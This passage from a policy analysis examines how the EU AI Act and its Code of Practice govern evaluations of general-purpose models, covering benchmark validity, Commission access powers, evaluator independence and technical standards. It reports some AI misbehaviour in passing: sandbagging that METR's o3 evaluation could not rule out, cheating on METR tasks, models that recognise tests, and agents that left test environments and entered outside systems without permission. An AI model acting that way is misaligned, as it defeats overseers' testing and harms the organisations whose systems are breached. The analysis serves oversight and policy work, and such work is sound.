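The chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice.

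The Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which can demand more than best practice. For example, if most providers test hacking ability with isolated exercises while a few research teams use simulated company networks with active defences, the exercises are best practice but the networks are probably the state of the art. Signatories would then have to use the networks or something better. A recital accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. If a model can't solve even the easiest exercises under strong elicitation, for instance, a simulated network may be unnecessary.

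This definition prevents providers from lowering the standard by all agreeing to use weak tests. But it doesn't specify who decides where the forefront is, or whether a method counts if only one company has it and keeps it secret. A new method may also be less reliable than an old one, though the validity requirements help with this, since a method can't be acceptable just because it is new. Providers must record why they chose a method and give that record to the AI Office on request.

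The glossary also defines "appropriate", which Article 51 leaves undefined. In the Code, the term means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

### A hacking test judged against the Code

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer has run on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers reported about eight 2025 models with the Code's elicitation rules. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in the cyber evaluations and some results for five attempts in the evaluations of chemical, biological and similar risks.

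Allowing five attempts can raise a score considerably. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. In hacking, success within five attempts can be a realistic measure of misuse, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again. In biology, a user may need weeks of laboratory work to learn which of five answers is right, so the same measure may overstate the practical danger. It is still a cautious choice under a rule meant to avoid understating a model's abilities.

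Good elicitation meets only one of the Code's demands. Suppose a provider reports that its model solved 24 of 40 hacking exercises, or 60%, and gives no further details:

| Demand | What the score leaves open | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The 95% interval runs from 45% to 74%, and the solutions may have leaked | More exercises, repeated runs, a search of the training data |
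| External validity | Each exercise may have one planted flaw and no defenders | Tests on a simulated network, with a list of its differences from real ones |
| Reproducibility | Nobody outside the company can check the result | Code, prompts and tasks for the AI Office |
| Elicitation | The model may have had one attempt and poor tools | Several attempts with the tools a real attacker would have |
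| Safeguards | Some of the 16 failures may be refusals | The same test on the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Staff and time | The testers may have missed faults in the exercises | Security experts with about 20 business days |

If ten of the 16 failures were refusals, the model solved 24 of the 30 exercises it attempted, or 80%. This could affect the release decision, because signatories must define measurable risk levels in terms of capability and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation. If the provider's next risk level starts at 70%, a reported 60% doesn't establish that the model is below it, because the interval extends past 70% and some of the failures may have been refusals.

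Even an experienced team can fall short of these standards. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol lacked internal validity because it depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating. Still, it was useful that METR reported results under several scoring rules, because any one of them alone would have badly misled readers.

### Safety benchmarks as a measure of risk

General benchmarks measure ability, but a capable model isn't necessarily dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines whether tests of harmful behaviour could also help to classify models. Vanschoren and two other researchers proposed the six-test basket in the same JRC collection. This study uses the third draft of the Code, but the final version names the same four risks.

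He finds many safety tests but uneven coverage. One survey lists 144 safety evaluation datasets, but many are narrow, and many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity testing is quite mature, with tests of offensive skills and of a model's vulnerability to malicious instructions. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test is a game in which one AI system tries to persuade another to transfer money, which may be a poor guide to how well it could persuade people.

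Vanschoren proposes a two-stage assessment. The first stage applies an efficient set of tests for capabilities, manipulation and loss of control to every general-purpose model. A model below the capability threshold normally needs no further testing if the other tests raise no concerns. The second stage applies more demanding tests for specific risks to models above the threshold and to any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. He leaves the threshold to a multidisciplinary expert group and suggests updating the safety benchmarks every six months, like the capability benchmarks.

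He calls this a "dual-trigger" system, but it is unclear whether a model would need to fail one kind of test or both to enter the upper tier. His recommendation refers to a combination of high capabilities and harmful tendencies, but elsewhere he wants safety tests to identify dangerous models that aren't among the most capable. Requiring both would exempt a leading model that behaves well, which conflicts with Article 51(1)(a), under which high-impact capabilities are enough. Accepting either would add a ground that point (a) doesn't contain, so the Commission would have to use its power to designate models under point (b).

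Safety scores are also easier to change than capabilities. Vanschoren cites AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether models resist dangerous requests in 12 areas, and notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time. If a provider trains its model to refuse such requests, its failure rate might fall from 12% to 2%. The model's knowledge may be unchanged, and someone who removes the safeguards can still use that knowledge. The lower failure rate is good evidence that the safeguards work, but little evidence of whether the model belongs in the upper tier.

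Vanschoren recognises that fixed safety tests may miss complex harms and that expert adversaries may get around them, so he considers red-teaming and monitoring after release indispensable. Safety benchmarks are therefore most useful as one part of an Article 55 evaluation.

### How well popular benchmarks cover the Code's risks

Providers that used popular benchmarks for that evaluation would leave most of the Code's risks untested. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) classified 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities they test. They chose five benchmarks from the documentation of five leading developers and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. They left out coding and mathematics tests such as HumanEval and GSM8K, which they considered less relevant to safety.

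Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, classified the questions. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers chose Gemini because its labels matched the experts' more closely than those of two other models did. The agreement between its labels and the experts', corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up and 31.2% tested reliability. The labels overlap, so these shares can't be added together. Gemini found no questions at all on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. The team also grouped the labels under the Code's four risks, but the resulting coverage figures look better than they are:

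| Risk | Questions counted as relevant | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

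The figure for manipulation is so high because it includes every question labelled as testing for false statements or bias. But a wrong date for a battle shows almost nothing about a model's ability to manipulate voters. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that many of these questions test for false statements only incidentally. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control are labelled as testing for misalignment with human intentions, but most of these test knowledge of ethical theories, not the model's own behaviour.

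The question total is also inflated. The study counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but the test has about 14,000. The larger number appears to include roughly 100,000 auxiliary training questions from other datasets, which would make up half of the collection. Averaging across benchmarks limits the effect but doesn't remove it, because MMLU's profile is still based mostly on those questions.

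The accuracy of the rare labels is also uncertain. At the rate Gemini found them, a sample of 597 would contain on average about 0.05 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so the human check shows very little about whether Gemini recognises such questions. Gemini may have applied the label narrowly, since MMLU has a whole subject on virology and Gemini found only 16 such questions in the entire exam.

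The study's categories also differ slightly from those in the final Code. The study uses 13 capabilities and nine propensities, while the Code lists 14 and ten. The study omits capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and it combines misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into one propensity.

These faults don't undermine the main finding. Even if Gemini had missed nine out of ten questions on offensive hacking, there would be only about 310 such questions among nearly 195,000. But the finding covers only six general benchmarks, and the researchers accept that companies also run specialised and often confidential tests. The finding shows that popular benchmarks aren't enough for an Article 55 evaluation, though they may still rank models well.

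### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories and the AI Office meet in the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on a model's use after release can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. CADE also reports that such data can complement evaluations done before release.

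The data could also show whether those evaluations had external validity. If a model rarely produced working attack code in tests but often does so for customers, the tests poorly predicted its behaviour in actual use. Under the Code, evidence that seriously undermines an evaluation's external validity is a reason to update the Model Report.

The taskforce also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which would let a provider accept more risk because competitors have already released comparable models. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, reports that the AI Office allows this only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It adds that the AI Office hasn't settled on a method for comparing the models. Comparing them would be difficult because a provider seldom has the same access to a competitor's model as to its own and may have to test it through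 different software.

Digital Magazin also suggests that use after release could move a model into another risk category with additional duties. This confuses classification under Article 51 with monitoring, which applies to models already in the upper tier. The taskforce's discussion of the Code didn't add a new way for models to enter that tier.

### Whether the criteria carry over to Article 51

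The Code's definition of "appropriate" can't simply be copied into Article 51. The Code defines the word for its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models that have already been classified. The legislators also worded the requirements of Articles 51 and 55 differently, which suggests they didn't intend the same standard for both.

Cost is another objection. If every provider had to follow the evaluation appendix to learn whether its model belonged in the upper tier, small companies would have to do some of the tier's most expensive work just to show that they were outside it. The law firm Paul, Weiss also notes that the Code is supposed to help providers meet existing duties without creating or extending any. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the upper tier's rules. They separately urged the Commission to update the compute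 threshold and explore capability-based thresholds, so they evidently didn't think the Code had solved the classification problem.

The two evaluations also measure different things. An uplift study might show that a model doubles an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task, but not how the model ranks against other models.

However, much of what makes a test sound doesn't depend on its purpose. If the answers have leaked or the software has cut off half the responses, the score is useless for measuring either a model's risk or its rank. The Code's validity criteria also fit recital 111, which requires tests to be strong predictors. No other text on evaluation methods has comparable support from independent experts, the Commission, the member states and the companies that have signed the Code.

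The Code contains a procedure that resembles classification. A signatory can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities. The provider must allow for uncertainty but may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also show that there are no materially different risk scenarios and no other reasons to expect more risk. The comparison uses one exact version of each model, which avoids the ambiguity in the JRC trial's entry for "gpt-4o".

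This procedure compares models skill by skill. Suppose the reference model scores 70%, 60% and 50% on three tests, and a new model scores 60%, 50% and 56%. The new model has the lower average, 55.3% compared with 60%, so a combined score like that of Hobbhahn and colleagues would rank it as weaker. Under the Code, its better result on the third test could still disqualify it from the exemption, especially if that test measured hacking.

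The example supports using lightweight benchmarks and a named reference model to decide which duties apply, but it doesn't settle whether Article 51 also calls for a skill-by-skill comparison of models. The exemption leaves the model in the upper tier, and refusing it only means that the provider has to do the full evaluation, so it makes sense to refuse whenever there is doubt. A mistaken classification is more serious because it imposes the whole set of duties.

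The best solution is to adopt the Code's criteria for a reliable result, but not its full workload:

| Demand in the Code | Role under Article 51 |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Applies fully, since a faulty test can't establish a model's rank |
| External validity | Applies to general ability; realistic attack scenarios are unnecessary |
| Reproducibility | Applies fully, since the provider and the Commission must be able to check each other's results |
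| Elicitation that matches attackers | Does not apply, because the aim is a fair comparison |
| Elicitation that matches expected use | Applies if the reference model gets equivalent tools |
| Expert team and 20 business days | Reasonable for borderline models only |
| Tests of safeguards | Do not apply, because safeguards don't keep a model out of the tier |

A court could use the Code in this way without treating it as binding, by accepting it as evidence of what experts consider reliable. The argument would be strongest against the Commission, which could hardly endorse these criteria for providers and then classify a model using a test that nobody could reproduce. It would also count against a signatory that submitted contaminated or incomplete results to rebut a classification. A provider that hadn't signed the Code could propose other criteria, but would have to explain why they made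 its results at least as reliable.

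## Evaluations by the Commission and independent evaluators

Under the Code, the provider designs, runs and reports most of its own tests. The AI Office can check the results under Article 92 of the Act by itself evaluating the model or appointing experts to do so. Providers that sign the Code normally also have to engage outside evaluators. These arrangements differ in who chooses the testers, how closely they can examine the model and how much the public learns.

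### When the Commission can test a model

Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation, and only one of them, checking compliance, requires it to have asked the provider for information first. The AI Office must consult the AI Board in both cases. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing before requesting access to the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It was adopted on 20 July 2026, two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It allows access only for the purposes in Article 92, so testing a model to classify it still has to count as a compliance check. If a provider claimed that its model, trained with half the threshold compute, was well behind the leading models, the AI Office would have to ask for the evidence and find it inadequate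 before running its own tests. This shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since a provider that has barely tested its model will have little evidence to send.

Before the Commission fines a provider for breaking the rules, it sends preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to respond. According to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the draft regulation allowed only 14 days and limited the response to 50 pages. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

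### Access to the model

The Commission requests access through a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but it can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees:

| Type of access | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send prompts and read the answers, as customers do |
| Model weights | Fine-tune the model to remove refusals, or study its internal calculations |
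| Source code | Check how the surrounding software changes inputs and answers |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and under what conditions |
| System state during an interaction | Inspect or change what the model is working with between steps |
| Internal access, up to employee level | Use versions, tools and records that customers never see |

Outside testers usually get only API access, according to the Future of Life Institute's consultation response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The response cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR called "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing.

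API access is still enough for some purposes. If the AI Office only wants to repeat a provider's benchmark runs, it mainly needs the same settings, and demanding the weights would probably go beyond what that aim requires. Deeper access matters when testers need to explain a low score. With the weights, for example, they could fine-tune the model on a few similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply, which would suggest that it already had the ability.

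The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which can determine whether an evaluation is feasible. With 200 agent tasks, five attempts at each and half an hour per attempt, testing takes 500 hours if the provider allows one session at a time, but ten hours if it allows 50. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, so a provider that sets a low usage limit could breach its duties.

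To protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality, the Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that could track its access. A provider that saw the prompts could train its model on hidden test questions, or adapt the model's behaviour to the test, which is the risk that concerns Uuk. But without logs, the provider has no record of its own for checking the results. If a software fault cut off half the model's answers, as seems to have happened to DeepSeek-R1 in the JRC trial, only the testers' files would show it. The chapter on evaluations doesn't require testers to keep complete logs, but the Commission could instruct them to.

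### Choosing and checking the experts

The Commission can find experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest and keeping a standing list of suitable applicants, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or by buying the work under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Procurement would let it hire an evaluation company with its own engineers and software, which few individual experts have.

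To assess an expert's independence, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and maintain suitable security.

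The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment because of the objection only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This standard of proof makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another. It also means the Commission could keep an expert about whom there are reasonable but unproven doubts.

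The consultation on the draft ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The Future of Life Institute supported the broad access powers and the rule on logging, but wanted stricter safeguards and more openness. The final text adopts some of its suggestions, though this doesn't prove that its response was the reason:

| What the institute asked for | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Experts must declare their interests | Required |
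| The Commission must dismiss experts whose independence is compromised | The Commission may dismiss them if serious doubts arise |
| From August 2028, conflicts of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months exclude an expert | Contracts in that period are one factor to consider |
| Experts may not work for a provider for 12 months afterwards | No such rule in the chapter on evaluations |
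| The length of an evaluation must reflect the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length in that chapter |
| The Commission must publish summaries of its findings | No such duty in that chapter |
| Access must cover versions with and without safeguards | Not mentioned, but the general access powers are broad enough |
| Interim measures must be available after proceedings open | Available only before then |

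Uuk compares the draft with the rules for medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the previous five years. He notes that the focus on contracts overlooks research grants, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. This gap matters for AI evaluators, because a research group that depends on free computing power from a company may be as reluctant to criticise that company as a paid contractor would be.

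The final rules are stricter than the institute's proposal in one respect. The institute wanted no restrictions based on past ties until 2 August 2028, because there are so few qualified people and this would let engineers move straight from AI companies into evaluation. Taken literally, the proposal would have let someone evaluate a model they had helped train a month earlier. The Commission can now weigh past ties case by case, which seems better, although experts and providers will find its decisions harder to predict.

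### No prescribed test method

The European Commission's rules cover access and people in detail, but the chapter on evaluations doesn't specify a test method, prompts, tools, number of runs, scoring rules or a way to compare a model with others. It refers to an "appropriate evaluation" without defining the term, so the main uncertainty in Article 51 remains when the Commission does the testing.

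A more ambitious approach once seemed likely. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that participants in a Commission workshop had peer-reviewed model evaluations, and that the results would inform an implementing act on how evaluations must be conducted.

There are good reasons not to put a method in a regulation. The JRC's basket of benchmarks was largely out of date within 18 months, and if a regulation had prescribed it, the Commission would have had to amend the law each time a test became saturated. A published protocol would also help providers prepare their models for it. Without a prescribed method, however, two providers could face evaluations of very different difficulty, and neither could hold the Commission to a written standard.

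The Commission could reduce this problem without fixing the tests in law. For each evaluation, it could choose the tasks, tools, scoring rules and treatment of errors before seeing any results, and give the provider this plan afterwards. The hidden questions would stay secret, and nobody could accuse the testers of choosing a scoring rule to get the result they wanted. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which shows how much a tester without such a plan could influence the result by choosing the scoring rule.

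Providers can check the results to some extent once they receive preliminary findings. The Commission must give them every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential material removed. A limited number of the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see unredacted documents if they don't pass the contents on. They could, for example, compare their client's answers with a competitor's question by question.

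However, the right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether raw test logs count as internal. The logs shouldn't, because without them the provider's experts couldn't check how the testers arrived at the score.

### Scoring the evaluators whom providers engage

The independence rules described above apply only to experts appointed by the Commission. The AI Office is developing a separate system to score the qualifications and independence of evaluators engaged by providers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, expressly excludes the scientific panel and the Commission's own experts from this work.

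The AI Office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts took part from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected, which had experience in evaluation or AI governance. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the report that the AI Office published on 21 October. Evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to test models for systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

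Participants reacted positively overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring works and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in the written report, which it describes as its current view, open to change as the field develops.

Financial independence is hard to define when the provider pays for the evaluation. An evaluator that gets €800,000 of its €2 million annual income from one AI company would lose 40% of that income if the client left, so it has a strong reason to avoid an unwelcome conclusion even if the company never interferes. Limiting the share of income from one client would help, but it would also favour large consultancies over small specialist groups, which may be better at finding dangerous capabilities.

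The AI Office should set separate minimum scores for qualifications and independence, because great skill doesn't make up for a conflict of interest. If it only averaged the two scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence would get 6, the same as one with 6 for both.

The two sets of rules may also work against each other. An organisation that has tested models for several AI companies will have the experience needed for a high qualification score, but those contracts count against it if the Commission later considers appointing it under Article 92. With so few experienced evaluators, some organisations may have to choose between working for the companies and working for the regulator.

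### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluations are short tests of a nearly finished model. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators work with the provider over an extended period and have access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop on this approach in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants: workshop on evaluations of GPAI models with systemic risk* of 27 November 2026.

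The main argument for embedding evaluators is that some risks arise before release or outside formal tests. In July, OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked the developer platform Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). An evaluator who receives a finished model through an API learns little about such incidents, while one who can read incident records and monitoring data might recognise a pattern before it leads to an attack.

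Long-term access also helps with models that recognise tests. The evaluators can compare a model's test results with its behaviour when the company's own engineers use it. They can also follow a model through training instead of fitting all their work into the few weeks before a planned release.

The AI Office has not settled on a design. Its call asks experts about many of the details:

- **Qualifications:** what embedded evaluators need beyond the general criteria, how to judge experience covered by confidentiality agreements, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators publicly
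- **Access:** whether it should include internal-only models, training data, deployment logs and notice of new training methods, and whether it should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term
- **Disputes:** who can widen the scope of an evaluation, and what happens if the provider disagrees
- **Publication:** what evaluators may publish, when a provider may redact or delay it, and how a report should show that something is missing

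The call points to three existing proposals as guides. GovAI, a research organisation, has published a white paper on embedded assessments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, has proposed a set of principles, and the AI Evaluator Forum has set out minimum conditions in a public letter. The AI Office particularly wants to hear from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to do so soon. They know the practical problems best, but some could also sell these evaluations, which gives them an interest in how demanding the requirements become and who meets them.

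Independence is harder to maintain on a long assignment than in a short test. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for a year may start to see risks as the company does, or hope for a job there. The AI Office is considering rotation and cooling-off periods to prevent this. The drawback of both is that each new evaluator needs time to learn the company's systems.

Secrecy may be a greater problem. Embedded evaluators see trade secrets and security weaknesses, so a provider has legitimate reasons to review their reports before publication. But it could also use this review to hide embarrassing findings. Misuse would be easier to spot if every deletion were marked and the evaluators could state whether the missing material affects their conclusions, which is one of the options raised in the call. Ideally, the AI Office would receive the full version.

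The questions in the call don't cover who should pay. Two evaluators at each of ten providers would mean 20 full-time specialists, plus the engineers who support them. If the providers pay, the problem of financial independence returns on a larger scale. A levy on all providers, which the AI Office would distribute, would weaken the link between a company and its evaluators, but it would probably need new legislation.

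Hungary has proposed a variant in which EU safety teams would work inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, considers access necessary but not enough. Companies still decide what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and she argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without prescribing them.

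Her criticism is slightly too broad, since signatories of the Code already have to record why they chose a method. But those records go to the AI Office, whereas a public taxonomy would let outsiders compare companies. It would also help with classification, where the choice of tools and number of attempts can determine a model's rank.

Article 92 probably doesn't allow the Commission to place evaluators in a company permanently. The Commission can demand employee-level access for a particular evaluation, but that access must serve one of the article's purposes and would have to end when the evaluation did. For now, embedded evaluation depends on providers' cooperation. That could change, because the Code requires signatories to use evaluations that are at least state of the art. If embedding becomes the leading way to assess loss of control, for instance, a signatory that refuses it may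 have to explain why its own method is just as good.

### The first requests and ENISA's tests

The AI Office started enforcement by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend.

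One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The other set concerned copyright and summaries of training data.

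Reports differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq say "more than 30" companies were asked about copyright, while The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) uses the same figure for all the requests. The Commission hasn't named the companies, so it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

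Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that models with systemic risk prompted additional questions about Article 55. He also infers that the AI Office expects every provider to have checked whether its model meets the systemic-risk criteria. This is demanding for a provider below the compute threshold, since the Commission hasn't told it which tests to use.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Euractiv, if a provider doesn't answer one, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine.

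On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received about a week after the launch on 3 September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra*.

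Access to Mythos took much longer. Anthropic previewed the model in April and proposed giving ENISA access in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access. The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to the model. ENISA's access also doesn't cover the newer Mythos 5.1, so its results may soon be of little use for assessing Anthropic's most capable model.

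Clubic presents the tests as an early use of Article 55, but the power to demand access is in Article 92. The Commission attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, so the arrangement looks voluntary. Neither report describes ENISA's test methods, the depth of its access or its findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests would meet the Code's standards. The tests may also have a different purpose, since Anthropic had been giving selected institutions access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

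### The AI Office's capacity

Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. ENISA also provides cybersecurity support. In July, the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. His role includes supporting model testing and evaluation.

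As a rough estimate, suppose the AI Office tested one model from each of 15 providers for the Code's four main risks, with five people spending 20 working days on each risk for each model. That would take 6,000 person-days. Forty people working 220 days a year provide 8,800, so testing would use more than two thirds of their time and leave little for reading providers' reports, handling incidents or dealing with classification disputes. The leading companies also release several models a year, and testing all of them would take longer.

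The AI Office will therefore have to evaluate a few models in depth and rely on outside experts for much of the work. It could repeat cheap benchmark runs for more providers, especially where a reported score is close to a classification threshold or much lower than the model's published results. For more demanding tests of systemic risk, it will need the standing list of experts and procurement contracts that the implementing regulation allows.

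## What technical standards could settle

The AI Office will depend on test results from providers, outside evaluators and its own small staff, and it can compare those results only if the testers work and report in similar ways. The EU usually achieves this consistency for products through technical standards, which are specifications that experts agree on. The AI Act gives some of them legal force. None yet covers general-purpose models, and even a good standard could settle only part of what Article 51 leaves open.

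### How a standard gains legal force

The Commission starts the process by sending a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The request names the legal requirements that the standard should cover. For AI, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, JTC 21, drafts the standard. The draft then goes to a public enquiry for comment, and the members of CEN and CENELEC normally hold a formal vote.

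An adopted standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that it assesses the finished text and cites it if satisfied. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

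Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a model that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the obligations that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. If a cited standard specified how to test a model for hacking skills, a provider that followed it would only have to show that it had done so, and the AI Office would have to prove that the evaluation still fell short of Article 55. Providers could still lawfully use other methods, but they would have to show that those methods were adequate.

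The Commission's checklist for assessing standards uses the word "appropriate", as Article 51 does. Under the checklist, tests should be "reproducible and appropriate" so that they demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and the text of a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should also concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. Applied strictly, this last criterion would exclude the Code of Practice's rules on qualified testers and sufficient time, although a sound evaluation depends on both.

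Article 41 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It can do so only if the standards bodies have refused its request for a standard, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or does too little for fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable period. A provider that doesn't follow the specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

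All these conditions require the Commission to have requested standards, which it hasn't done for general-purpose models. Without a request, it can't use its own fallback either. The Code doesn't give providers of these models a presumption of conformity, and no other document currently does.

### Why a standard can't fix the classification test

Articles 40 and 41 apply to Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, which contain providers' duties. The classification rules, Articles 51 and 52, are in Section 1. A provider could therefore test its model exactly as a cited standard prescribed, get a low score, and still have no presumption that the model was outside the upper tier.

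The presumption would also be a poor fit for classification. It helps a company show that it has met a requirement, whereas classification determines which requirements apply, based on whether the model has high-impact capabilities.

Only a delegated act can give a benchmark or a new threshold legal effect under Article 51. The Commission could refer to a standard in such an act, for example by accepting only scores from tests that follow the standard. The Commission would probably have to name a dated edition. Otherwise, the standards bodies could change which models belong in the upper tier by revising their text, and Parliament and the Council would have no chance to object. But each update would then need both a new edition and a new delegated act.

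A standard would be useful even without a delegated act. A court could treat it as evidence of what experts consider a reliable test, and a provider could rely on it when contesting a classification. Article 55 also requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools", so a standard could have direct legal effect under that article. The standard's rules on software settings or statistics would work equally well in a classification test.

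A standard could specify how to write, store and replace hidden test questions, but the questions themselves would have to stay outside it. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

### JTC 21 and its delays

JTC 21's work for the Act concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It made the request in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.

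The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. When the European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because its concept of risk differed from the Act's.

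In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. In that case, JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

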